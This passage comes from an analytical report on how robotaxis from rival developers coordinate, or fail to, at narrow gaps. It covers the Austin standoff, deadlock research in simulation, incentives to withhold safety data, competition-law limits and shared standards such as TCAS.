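A convention is a rule for who acts first, and it can settle this only if all parties follow the same one. One developer might program its cars to let the uphill car go first. Another might have the car with parked vehicles on its side of the road wait. Each rule works when a developer tests its own cars with each other.

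Both firms' rules are sensible, but they conflict when the parked vehicles are on the uphill car's side. If the first firm's car is driving uphill and the second firm's car is coming down, both cars go and nearly collide. If the cars swap places, both wait and neither gets through.

### Random waiting

Cars that share a rule can get stuck too. Suppose the rule is to wait two seconds, set off, and stop again if the other car moves. Two cars that arrive together will both wait, set off and stop. Because the same program takes the same action when given the same information, they can repeat this forever.

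Slight differences between real sensors and clocks will end some of these standstills by chance. They don't help when both cars follow a simpler rule such as "wait until the other car has passed", because that rule has no time limit.

A better remedy is for each car to pick one of four time slots at random and set off in that slot unless the other car has already moved. The two cars have 16 equally likely combinations of slots, and four of those are ties, so 75% of standstills end in the first round. With $n$ slots, the chance that two cars are still stuck after $k$ rounds is

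$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With four slots, the chance that two cars are still tied is about 6% after two rounds and 1.6% after three. With three cars, one sets off alone in the first round about 66% of the time.

Each slot has to be long enough for a car to detect that the other has started moving. A car pulling away at 1 m/s² would take three seconds to pass Talos's 3 m/s threshold for movement, so four slots would have to last at least 12 seconds.

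Unlike a convention, random waiting works even if only one developer adopts it. If a rival's car always sets off in the second slot, a car that picks one of four slots at random will tie with it only one time in four. A convention that fixes the order is quicker, but everyone has to agree to it. Airliners use one: their collision-avoidance equipment breaks ties by comparing the aircraft's identification codes.

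Good timing is not enough on some streets. If two cars are facing each other with no room to pass, one has to reverse, and it can do so only if the road behind it is clear.

### The Austin standoff

Three driverless taxis from different companies, a Waymo, a Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi) and a Tesla Cybercab, blocked each other in Austin, Texas. *Video Captures 3 Cybertaxis in Texas Behaving Like Human Drivers*, on the site of the radio station 610 KONA, dates the incident to 25 October 2026. It says that the Waymo had driven round a stopped Cybercab and that the Zoox was then in its way.

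The fullest description comes from *誰會讓路？* in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Parked vehicles lined both sides of a narrow street. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, but the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Zoox came towards them, then reversed a little at a time until a parked vehicle behind it left no more room. The Waymo kept moving closer to the Zoox, although by then it had space to drive past.

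*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), an article that a user uploaded to the Chinese news site iFeng, says that the Cybercab backed up to make room and moved back and forth several times but failed to end the standoff. Herger's blog post *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026), which embeds the video, does not say which car reversed.

World Journal's version is more likely to be right. It reports what stopped the reversing car, whereas iFeng's article seems to get a basic fact wrong. iFeng describes Austin as the only city where all three companies run robotaxi services and says Zoox arrived there in March 2026. But in late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) listed Austin among the cities where Zoox had yet to start public service.

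World Journal also says the video stops before the cars get free, so it is unclear whether they got free by themselves. None of these accounts quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

One viewer guessed in a comment thread that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back. This would help explain the standoff. Zoox's vehicles can drive in either direction without turning round, as the Los Angeles Times notes, so a Zoox backing away from a Waymo would look much like one driving off ahead of it, and a car would normally follow a vehicle that is driving off. If the guess is right, the Zoox made the standoff worse by backing away.

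In another Austin standoff, in early November 2026, a Cybercab passenger photographed a Waymo stopped head-on in front of his car. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays the passenger's explanation that the Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind, so the Cybercab couldn't move forwards or back. But if the passenger is right, one car's mistake while turning caused the standoff, and a human driver in the Cybercab would have been just as stuck.

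Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* reports that an earlier encounter between a Tesla and a Waymo at a narrow gap took five minutes to resolve. Its source is a post by a self-described Tesla enthusiast. People film and share these encounters because they are funny, so the clips can't show how often robotaxis from different firms get stuck or pass without trouble.

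### What makes a standstill a deadlock

A deadlock is a standstill in which systems wait for each other in a loop. To find one, engineers draw a wait-for graph, with a dot for each car and an arrow from each waiting car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, no car in the loop can move until one of them changes its plan. Four cars that reach a crossroads together and each give way to the car on their right form such a loop, even though each is following a common traffic rule.

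In World Journal's account of Austin, the Waymo waited for the Zoox to clear the road, and the Zoox could not leave until the Waymo moved, so the two formed a loop. The Cybercab was also stuck, but it was outside the loop because neither of the other cars was waiting for it. If there was room beside the Zoox, the Waymo was not blocked, and the loop existed only because the Waymo's software did not use the gap.

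### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Deadlocks are rare in random traffic because the cars have to reach the same place at almost the same time. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for them. The program runs a simulated traffic scene, scores how close it came to a deadlock, then changes the scene and runs it again. It flags a deadlock when it finds a loop of cars in which each car has stood still for about five seconds and another car's predicted path crosses its own.

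The score has two parts. One counts the places where the cars' paths cross. The other looks at each crossing place $R$ and measures how closely two cars competed for it:

$$\phi_R = \min_{i \neq j}\left(|t_i - t_j| + v_i + v_j\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which car $i$ reaches that place, and $v_i$ is its speed there. The formula adds seconds to metres per second, which is harmless because the score only ranks scenes. A low value means two slow cars arrived almost together. If one car arrived four seconds before the other, STCLocker starts the first car two seconds later and the second two seconds earlier. It can also add a car whose route crosses the others.

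Cheng and colleagues tested two driving systems, Roach and OpenCDA, at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA uses hand-written rules, and its cars exchange messages. They compared STCLocker with random scenes and with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that looks for safety violations among several automated cars. They also watched the recordings to check which deadlocks were real. The table gives totals across the four locations, averaged over five runs.

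| Driving system | Search method | Deadlocks flagged | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random scenes | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random scenes | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Across Roach and OpenCDA, STCLocker flagged 188.2 deadlocks and DoppelTest flagged 58.8. About half of STCLocker's were real, so it is fairer to compare confirmed deadlocks. STCLocker found nearly nine times as many of these as random scenes did for Roach, but only 1.7 times as many as DoppelTest did for OpenCDA.

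Cheng and colleagues conclude from the flagged cases that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, which they find surprising. The confirmed cases give little support for this, since the two systems are almost level. However, exchanging messages did not prevent OpenCDA's deadlocks. In one, a car slowed down to join a line of cars on a motorway, while the leader of that line slowed down to avoid the joining car, until both stopped.

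All the cars in a scene ran the same software, and the simulator gave them perfect information about their surroundings, so neither competing developers nor faulty sensors caused these deadlocks. The counts are weak evidence of how often deadlocks happen on real roads, because the program was designed to search for problems.

### A roadside referee

A deadlock is hard to resolve from inside one car, since no car can see the whole loop or order the others to move. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, propose a roadside computer that can do both. Their system, CoSafe, works as follows:

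1. Each automated car sends the roadside computer its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings.
2. The computer combines this with its own sensors and predicts the next three seconds of traffic.
3. It looks for likely collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and cars that have stopped for no good reason.
4. It chooses a set of paths for the cars in trouble that do not conflict with each other. Where two paths cross, the car that would get there first has priority, and the computer remembers this so that the order does not keep changing.
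5. Each car in trouble follows the path it receives. All other cars keep to their own plans.

The researchers tested CoSafe in simulation on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars and other traffic. They ran seven driving systems one at a time, with the same software on every automated car. Total deadlocks fell from 56 to 18, and collisions from 371 to 30.

For three of these systems, Wang and colleagues also tried ARGUS, an existing safeguard that monitors one car at a time and takes control when it detects a hazard.

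| Software on every car | Collisions: none / ARGUS / CoSafe | Deadlocks: none / ARGUS / CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 / 10 / 2 | 4 / 6 / 1 |
| UniAD | 142 / 25 / 12 | 9 / 18 / 2 |
| VAD | 133 / 26 / 6 | 1 / 16 / 5 |

ARGUS prevented about four-fifths of the collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks, from 14 to 40, because the cars all gave way without knowing that the others were doing the same. This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer can improve its own car and make an interaction worse. A standstill is usually much better than a crash, so ARGUS is still worth using unless the cars are blocking an ambulance or standing on a motorway.

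CoSafe had a milder version of the same problem. With VAD, deadlocks rose from one to five while collisions fell from 133 to six. Some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work, and CoSafe cannot command a car to reverse, so it commanded them all to brake. It would have done little to help the Waymo and the Zoox if they really had no room to pass.

The researchers then mixed the software, giving the cars on each route TCP, UniAD and a third system called LMDrive in turn. CoSafe reduced deadlocks from six to two and collisions from 51 to nine. The figures without CoSafe may be more interesting:

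| Software, with no safeguard | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| TCP on every car | 21 | 4 |
| UniAD on every car | 142 | 9 |
| LMDrive on every car | 15 | 10 |
| All three mixed | 51 | 6 |

The mixed runs ranked in the middle for standstills. This supports the sceptics, because the mixed runs should have had the most if mixing developers' software were a major cause. However, six deadlocks are too few to reveal a modest effect, and these are research programs, not the systems that commercial robotaxis use.

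Another test seems to count against random waiting. Using TCP, Wang and colleagues replaced CoSafe's choice of paths with simpler methods and left the rest in place. When cars in conflict braked at random, half of the time and for one to eight time steps, there were eight deadlocks and 26 collisions, worse than with no safeguard at all. A fixed priority for whichever car would arrive first led to only two deadlocks but still allowed 18 collisions.

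The likely reason is that the random method acted on cars that were already moving towards each other, and half of the time it did not make them brake. The four-slot scheme starts when both cars are standing still, and randomness works well for breaking that kind of tie but poorly for avoiding a collision.

CoSafe also depends on messages arriving quickly. When the computer's instructions arrived half a second late, TCP had three deadlocks instead of one and six collisions instead of two. The bigger obstacle is that CoSafe requires much more of developers than random waiting does, because they would have to send their cars' planned paths to a roadside computer and let it overrule them.

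### Agents that learned apart

Programs that learn can develop conventions that nobody wrote down. Agents often learn cooperative tasks by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Cross-play tests how well separately trained agents work together.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) explains the difference with a game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they win the amount written on it, and otherwise they win nothing. Nine levers pay $1 and one pays $0.90.

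Agents that practise together soon settle on one of the nine $1 levers and win every time. But their choice among the nine is arbitrary, so two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine and win about $0.11 on average. They would do much better by both choosing the $0.90 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Other-Play gets agents to learn this. During training, it randomly relabels the choices that are equivalent, so that an agent can't rely on its partner meaning the same thing by "lever 4". An agent that picks one of the nine $1 levers will then rarely match its partner, so it learns to choose the odd one. Hu and colleagues also used the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. Self-play agents scored well with their usual partners but badly with separately trained ones, and Other-Play narrowed the gap.

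For the method to work between rival developers, both have to use it, and somebody has to tell the program which choices are equivalent. It also fails when no choice stands out. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so a country has to pick one.

Language models may have an advantage here, because different companies train them on much of the same text, from which they may learn the same human conventions. The evidence is mixed. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), models played a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People can solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, even with a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

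So a model can recognise a convention and still not follow it. But GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is a poor guide to the agents companies sell in 2026.

### One design or many

The driving-safety advocates in the Digital Trends article saw one shared design as the answer to coordination problems between separately designed machines. Every car would follow the same conventions, and a single developer could test them all together.

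Waymo's cars already share a design, but they still get stuck with each other. In December 2025, three of them blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that Waymo confirmed the incident to The Epoch Times and said two of the cars had been making a multi-point turn without passengers. Those two had bumped slightly, according to International Business Times UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*. The third car could not get past, and residents could not leave their driveways. A worker in a safety vest opened the door of one car, which then backed up by itself.

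Two Waymos sat still at a Miami Beach intersection until one turned right. The video in Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* lasts only 21 seconds, so the standoff may have been no worse than two polite drivers hesitating.

These cases fit the theory. Identical cars are the most likely to make the same choice at the same moment, so a shared design helps only if it also includes a way to tell them apart, such as a random wait or an order of priority.

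A single design also creates the risk of a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems at once. One such failure stopped at least 100 robotaxis in Wuhan, China. If a city's robotaxis were divided equally among five unrelated designs, such a fault would stop a fifth of them. The rest could still carry passengers, though they would have to get around the stopped cars.

Cars can follow the same convention without running the same software, just as human drivers who think very differently follow one traffic code. Developers could agree on who goes first at a narrow gap and keep everything else separate, which would give most of the benefit of a single design with much less of the risk. The cars would still need to assess the situation the same way, since a rule based on who arrived first doesn't work if two cars disagree about which one that was.

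### The temptation to yield less

Commercial pressure can work against even a good convention, because passengers like to arrive early and a car that always waits for others will arrive late. In the give-way game, a car that pushes ahead loses nothing when it meets a car that waits.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the cars it meets also push. With the invented payoffs, pushing then pays better than waiting if

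$$-100q > -3q - 10(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q < \frac{10}{107} \approx 9\%$$

The first firm to make its cars more assertive benefits until other firms copy it. By then, everyone has more near-collisions than before.

Much of the benefit of pushing comes from avoiding standstills in which two cars both wait. If random waiting cut the delay from these standstills from 10 seconds to 2.5, a car would gain by pushing only when fewer than 2.5% of other cars pushed. A good way of breaking ties therefore makes cars less likely to get stuck and reduces what a firm can gain by making its cars push.

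Better emergency braking has the opposite effect. If it reduced the loss from 100 to 20 when both cars go, pushing would be advantageous in the original game until 37% of cars did it. A firm could even learn which makes of car always stop and have its own cars push only against those. Its cars could easily recognise those makes, especially a Zoox.

None of the Austin accounts shows that a company has done this. iFeng says the Waymo kept edging forward and would not give way, and 610 KONA repeats Instagram posts that called the car aggressive. But a car that mistook the Zoox for traffic pulling away ahead of it would have behaved the same way.

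Companies also have reasons to make their cars yield. A car that drives aggressively has more crashes, and its owner has to pay for some of them. Caution can also be good publicity. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes clips that Tesla published with its robotaxi safety report. In one, a Tesla stops completely while a Waymo makes a wide right turn into part of the Tesla's lane. In another, at night, a Tesla brakes when a car from Avride, a smaller robotaxi firm, pulls out too close to it.

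Tesla chose these clips, which make its own cars look good and its rivals look bad. Neither Waymo nor Avride answered Business Insider's questions about them. To find out whether one firm's cars give way less than another's, somebody would have to compare both firms' records of the same encounters.

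## Why competing developers withhold safety information

Companies rarely volunteer safety information. A developer that tells a rival how its self-driving cars behave can make both firms' cars safer, but it also reveals how good its product is and where it fails.

### What a rival would need

In the braking example, the follower's developer lacked one number, the hardest braking the leader's software would use. Most encounters require more information than that. For example, to prepare Talos for Skynet, MIT's team would have needed to know about Skynet's false obstacles.

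| Information | Use to a rival's safety engineers | What it reveals commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules, such as when a car gives way | Predicting what the car will do at a narrow gap | The results of years of engineering |
| Operating limits, such as maximum braking or the weather a car can handle | Choosing a safe gap, and expecting a stop when conditions worsen | Where the firm cannot yet offer a service |
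| Known faults | Leaving room in situations where the fault appears | Material for lawsuits and competitors' advertising |
| Software version | Knowing whether last month's observations still hold | How quickly the firm is improving, and which updates helped |
| Incident records, with mileage | Estimating how often encounters go wrong | The firm's crash rate, fleet size and growth |

Companies make similar points when they ask for secrecy. Tesla told the US road-safety regulator that one set of documents might reveal how it investigates incidents, how it learns from the data its vehicles collect and how its software works. In a court filing quoted by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, Tesla argued that disclosing version numbers would let competitors judge each version and count its crashes.

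Tesla had an interest in making the harm sound large, but the argument about versions is convincing. If crashes at junctions halved after one update, a rival would know that Tesla had found something worth copying.

Publishing its give-way rules could also make a firm's own cars less safe, by showing rivals which cars they can push past.

### A disclosure game

Suppose that when either of two firms publishes its safety information, it loses 4 in commercial advantage, but both firms gain 3 in safety because avoiding a crash between their cars helps both. These numbers are invented. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

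| | Firm B publishes | Firm B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A publishes | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Firm A stays silent | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both firms publish, each receives two benefits of 3 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2. But whatever B does, A ends up better off by 1 if it withholds its information. The same is true for B, so both withhold and gain nothing. Agreeing on who would go first was enough for the cars in the give-way game, but an agreement to publish is not enough here, because each firm gains by breaking it.

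The more firms there are, the more total benefit is lost when one withholds safety information. If one firm's publication gave each of the 26 companies that Li and colleagues counted in California a benefit of 3, the total benefit would be 78, and the publisher would still give up only 4. But the publisher would receive only 3 of the 78, so it would withhold the information.

A reporting mandate solves the problem if the expected penalty for withholding information is more than 1. If the regulator catches only one in ten firms that withhold it, the fine has to exceed 10. The regulator must also be able to tell a useful report from an empty one.

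Reciprocity can work without a regulator. An intermediary could hold each firm's file and release the files only when it has both. A firm then risks nothing by submitting, since it gains 2 if its rival also submits and 0 otherwise. Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose each firm publishes every year until the other stops. A firm that goes silent gains 3 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 2 every year. If $\delta$ is how much the firm values next year's gain compared with this year's, publishing is at least as good when

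$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \geq 3, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{3}$$

Most established companies are probably that patient. The harder problem is that a firm can leave the important parts out of the file it submits, so somebody has to check the contents.

Liability can push firms to publish safety information or to withhold it. If courts make a firm pay for crashes that its information would have prevented, liability works like a fine for withholding it. But publishing a fault gives injured people evidence against the firm. If that raised the cost of publishing from 4 to 7, each firm would lose 1 even when both published, so both would prefer secrecy.

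Companies have some reason to fear that their safety data will be used against them in court. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal 2019 crash, and a judge later upheld the $243 million verdict. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that Tesla had said it could not recover certain data from the car. The victims' lawyers recovered the data with outside help, and it showed that the car had detected the hazard seconds before the crash but had not braked. *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Minsky, 2026) describes a Florida ruling that a Tesla engineer must disclose publicly reported incidents in an internal database. Withholding safety data may therefore not protect a company once it is sued.

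The easiest change may be for firms to publish less. If they published only their braking limits, the publishing firm's loss might fall to 1 and the benefit to each firm to 2. A firm would then gain 1 by publishing even if its rival published nothing. If both published their limits, each would gain 3, more than if both published everything.

### Crash reports with the explanation missing

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. A company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report from the public as confidential business information.

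According to Electrek, Tesla was for most of a year the only operator of automated vehicles that redacted every crash narrative, the part of the report that explains what happened. GovTech's *Tesla, Waymo Report New Crashes as Robotaxis Face Scrutiny* shows the resulting difference in detail. Waymo described a collision with a flat wooden object just after 2 a.m. and another with a raccoon that ran into the road from the left. In the public part of its latest report, Tesla said that a robotaxi had hit a fixed object at 9 mph near roadworks, but did not identify the object.

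In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 of its robotaxi narratives, and one of them seems to explain that crash. Electrek (2026) reports that a safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator then took over and drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. An engineer at a rival company who read only the redacted report would probably have blamed Tesla's software for the crash.

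Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving in two of the 17 crashes. By July, Tesla had reported a third such crash, in Houston. Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

Electrek concluded from the narratives that Tesla's software was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. Tesla wrote the narratives, so this conclusion relies on the company's own account. If it is right, the information Tesla withheld mostly favoured the company, which looks more like a blanket policy than an attempt to hide particular faults.

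Tesla still blacks out almost everything in its reports on driver-assistance systems, which require a driver to supervise, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* counts redacted narratives in 99.9% of Tesla's 3,763 reports, compared with almost none at General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota. ArenaEV is a car news site that obviously dislikes the redaction policy, but the contrast matters because four large competitors publish their narratives and remain in business. Either publishing harms them less than Tesla fears, or they think they have less to hide.

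Reports can also arrive too late to be useful. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. By the time a rival read such a report, Tesla might have replaced the software involved.

### Crashes without mileage

A list of crashes means little without the distance driven. GovTech reports 15 crashes for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin between June 2025 and mid-February 2026, with a fleet of fewer than 40 cars, and 60 for Waymo, with 200 cars. Those are similar rates per car, at least 0.38 for Tesla and 0.30 for Waymo. But if each Waymo drove twice as far as each Tesla, Tesla's crash rate per mile would be at least 2.5 times Waymo's.

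The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, ran into this problem when it compared robotaxis with human drivers. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers cleaned the reports from 2021 to 2024:

1. They deleted hundreds of redundant records.
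2. They removed incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. This eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes.
3. They judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, of which 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise (a company then owned by General Motors), 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.
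4. They kept the 64 Waymo crashes that happened in driverless operation and divided them by about 50 million driverless miles.

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than human drivers' rate in the same places. This is good evidence about Waymo, although step 3 depends on the researchers' judgement. It isn't evidence about Zoox, whose 10 crashes could be a good or terrible record.

To study how well different companies' cars, such as Waymo's and Zoox's, cope with each other, researchers would need to know how often those cars meet as well as how far they drive. They could estimate how often the cars meet from records of where each car was at each moment, but competitors could use the same records to see where and when each company finds its customers.

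Encounters that end without a crash are mostly missing from the federal data. Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that companies need not report near misses, sudden unplanned stops or vehicles that block emergency crews. The Austin standoff would therefore not have appeared in NHTSA's data unless the cars had touched. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report these events, along with mileage, fleet size and operating conditions.

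The two senators also pointed out that Tesla counts its supervised Full Self-Driving system as involved in a crash only if the system was active within the last five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, NHTSA would count the system as involved and Tesla would not. Both senators are critics of Tesla and relied heavily on press reports, but the definitions differ regardless of their views. NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to compare companies.

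A regulator can ask for more information when a company needs its permission. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The vehicles needed an exemption from the usual rules because they have no manual controls, and Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* says the exemption depends on continued data reporting. These data help Waymo's engineers only if NHTSA shares some of them.

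### Trade secrets in regulators' files

Companies have gone to court to keep regulators from releasing information. In 2021, someone asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for Waymo's application to deploy driverless cars. The DMV let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets before releasing the file. According to GovTech, Waymo also blacked out some of the DMV's own questions. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it, and Waymo sued.

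In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge sided with Waymo in a tentative ruling. The case involved deleted passages about how the cars perform basic driving tasks and interact with support staff, the behaviour rules a rival would need. Gizmodo later quoted Waymo welcoming the injunction.

The case is a weak precedent for weighing secrecy against safety, because nobody argued for safety. The DMV did not oppose Waymo, and the person who wanted the file never appeared. The judge therefore found no evidence that keeping the passages secret for the time being would harm anyone. Another carmaker could have argued that it needed to know how Waymo's cars behave, but would then have had to explain why its own file should stay secret.

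The *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for Tesla's crash data. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the government could withhold Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions because releasing them would harm Tesla competitively. But Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge could not conclude the same about the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work.

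This distinction supports narrower disclosure. Information about the conditions a car can handle is useful to other developers, and a regulator failed to show that publishing it would cause commercial harm. The narratives may not be so sensitive either, since Tesla released its robotaxi narratives about a month after the ruling.

Safety analysis is difficult even among companies that want to cooperate, so ending secrecy would not solve everything. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2024) studied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers map who controls what and ask how each command could cause harm. They argue that the method assumes conditions that do not fully hold in the car industry, where several organisations develop parts of one vehicle at different levels of detail. Industry experts they interviewed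 recognised these difficulties. The study was about developing a single automated vehicle, where contracts can require suppliers to share information, whereas rival developers have no such contracts.

### When sharing becomes collusion

Competition law gives companies another reason to be careful about what they share. American and European law forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can be part of such an agreement. Two robotaxi firms can probably agree on how to signal that a car is about to reverse, but agreeing that neither will offer faster journeys than the other would be collusion, even if they called it a safety measure. Sharing detailed mileage data could also show each firm which districts the other planned to enter, so that they could avoid competing there.

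Technical talks between competitors can easily break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the firms' other discussions, such as those about a common filler neck for the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid. Safety engineers from rival robotaxi firms could similarly stay within the law by working on shared fittings and signals, but they would want a lawyer present.

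Cooperation can also shut out newcomers. Alexander and colleagues raise this concern about a central authority that finds a conflict between two makers' cars. The authority must decide which company has to change its design, without unfairly favoring the one that reached the market first.

Programs complicate the law further, because they may learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers whose programs set prices again and again. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible price. It usually chose the price with the best estimate but sometimes tried another. The programs could see past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers measured the result by

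$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit the programs earned. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopoly. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, pairs of programs typically ended up much closer to 1 than to 0. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The response made price cuts unprofitable, although nobody had programmed it.

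Later work questions how general this is. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let programs learn from prices they had not charged by calculating what those prices would have earned. Prices then fell to about the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin argue that such programs may settle on high prices because they stop exploring too early, not because they have learned to punish rivals for undercutting them. Customers would pay too much in either case, but stopping too early would be easier to fix.

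Another objection was that no real seller could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) weakened this objection by showing that pricing agents based on language models reached high prices quickly. There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing, so the result is suggestive.

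Competition law can discourage companies from sharing safety information. Companies that meet to discuss near misses between their cars have done nothing wrong, but competition authorities look for this kind of contact. Yet the law may not reach two programs that independently learn to charge high prices, because there is no agreement between the companies.

### Organisations that do share

Some industries share safety information anyway, usually through an intermediary that removes names. In aviation, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff use it to report hazards and mistakes in confidence. In return, the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

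US carmakers share data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). They tell MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which driver-assistance features their cars have, and MITRE matches this with police crash reports. The published results combine all the carmakers' data, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. PARTS has found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of rear-end crashes.

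In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an AI industry body, in 2023.

| Arrangement | What members share | Interactions between members' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Hazards, mistakes and near misses that staff describe | Included if somebody reports them, for example when two airlines' aircraft pass too close |
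| PARTS | Which cars have which driver-assistance features | Not examined in the published results, which estimate how well a feature works in the car that has it |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI models | No category of their own |

A few interactions would fit the Forum's categories. If one company's agent could trick another's into revealing a customer's data, a member could report this as a vulnerability. But if two agents caused harm while both worked as designed, like the booksellers' programs, neither company would have an obvious vulnerability to report.

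PARTS data could show whether particular combinations of systems collide unusually often, because police reports usually identify both vehicles in a crash. But the carmakers would have to agree to a comparison that might embarrass some of them.

Aviation's reporting system covers interactions best because it accepts near misses and because a pilot can describe what the other aircraft did. It also encourages reporting by offering the person who reports some protection from a penalty. Copying it for robotaxis would be difficult because a driverless car has no pilot who wants that protection. An engineer or remote operator would have to notice the problem in the logs. Removing names would not hide much either, since a report about a vehicle that can drive equally well in both directions is obviously about Zoox.

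Robotaxi companies could start by exchanging logs of encounters in which their cars obstructed each other. MIT and Cornell exchanged logs after MIT's Talos hit Cornell's Skynet, and neither could have explained the crash alone. Unlike the universities, the companies have robotaxi services to protect, but a minute of data reveals much less than a permit file. Each company would also receive the half of the record it lacks.

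## What rivals can share through common standards

Exchanging logs helps engineers after an encounter has gone wrong. To prevent that, the machines have to exchange information before they act, though they may need to exchange very little. For example, two airliners on a collision course only need to agree on which one climbs and which one descends, and neither airline has to explain how it flies its planes.

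A standard for exchanges between competing developers' systems has to define the messages and specify which system gives way when two compete for the same thing. Someone has to enforce the standard among firms, and participating systems also have to cope with systems that don't use it.

### How two airliners choose opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a unit aboard an aircraft that warns pilots about nearby traffic, independently of air traffic control. TCAS II, the type on large airliners, also tells pilots to climb or descend. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS II is not fully autonomous, but the units on two aircraft select the directions without human input.

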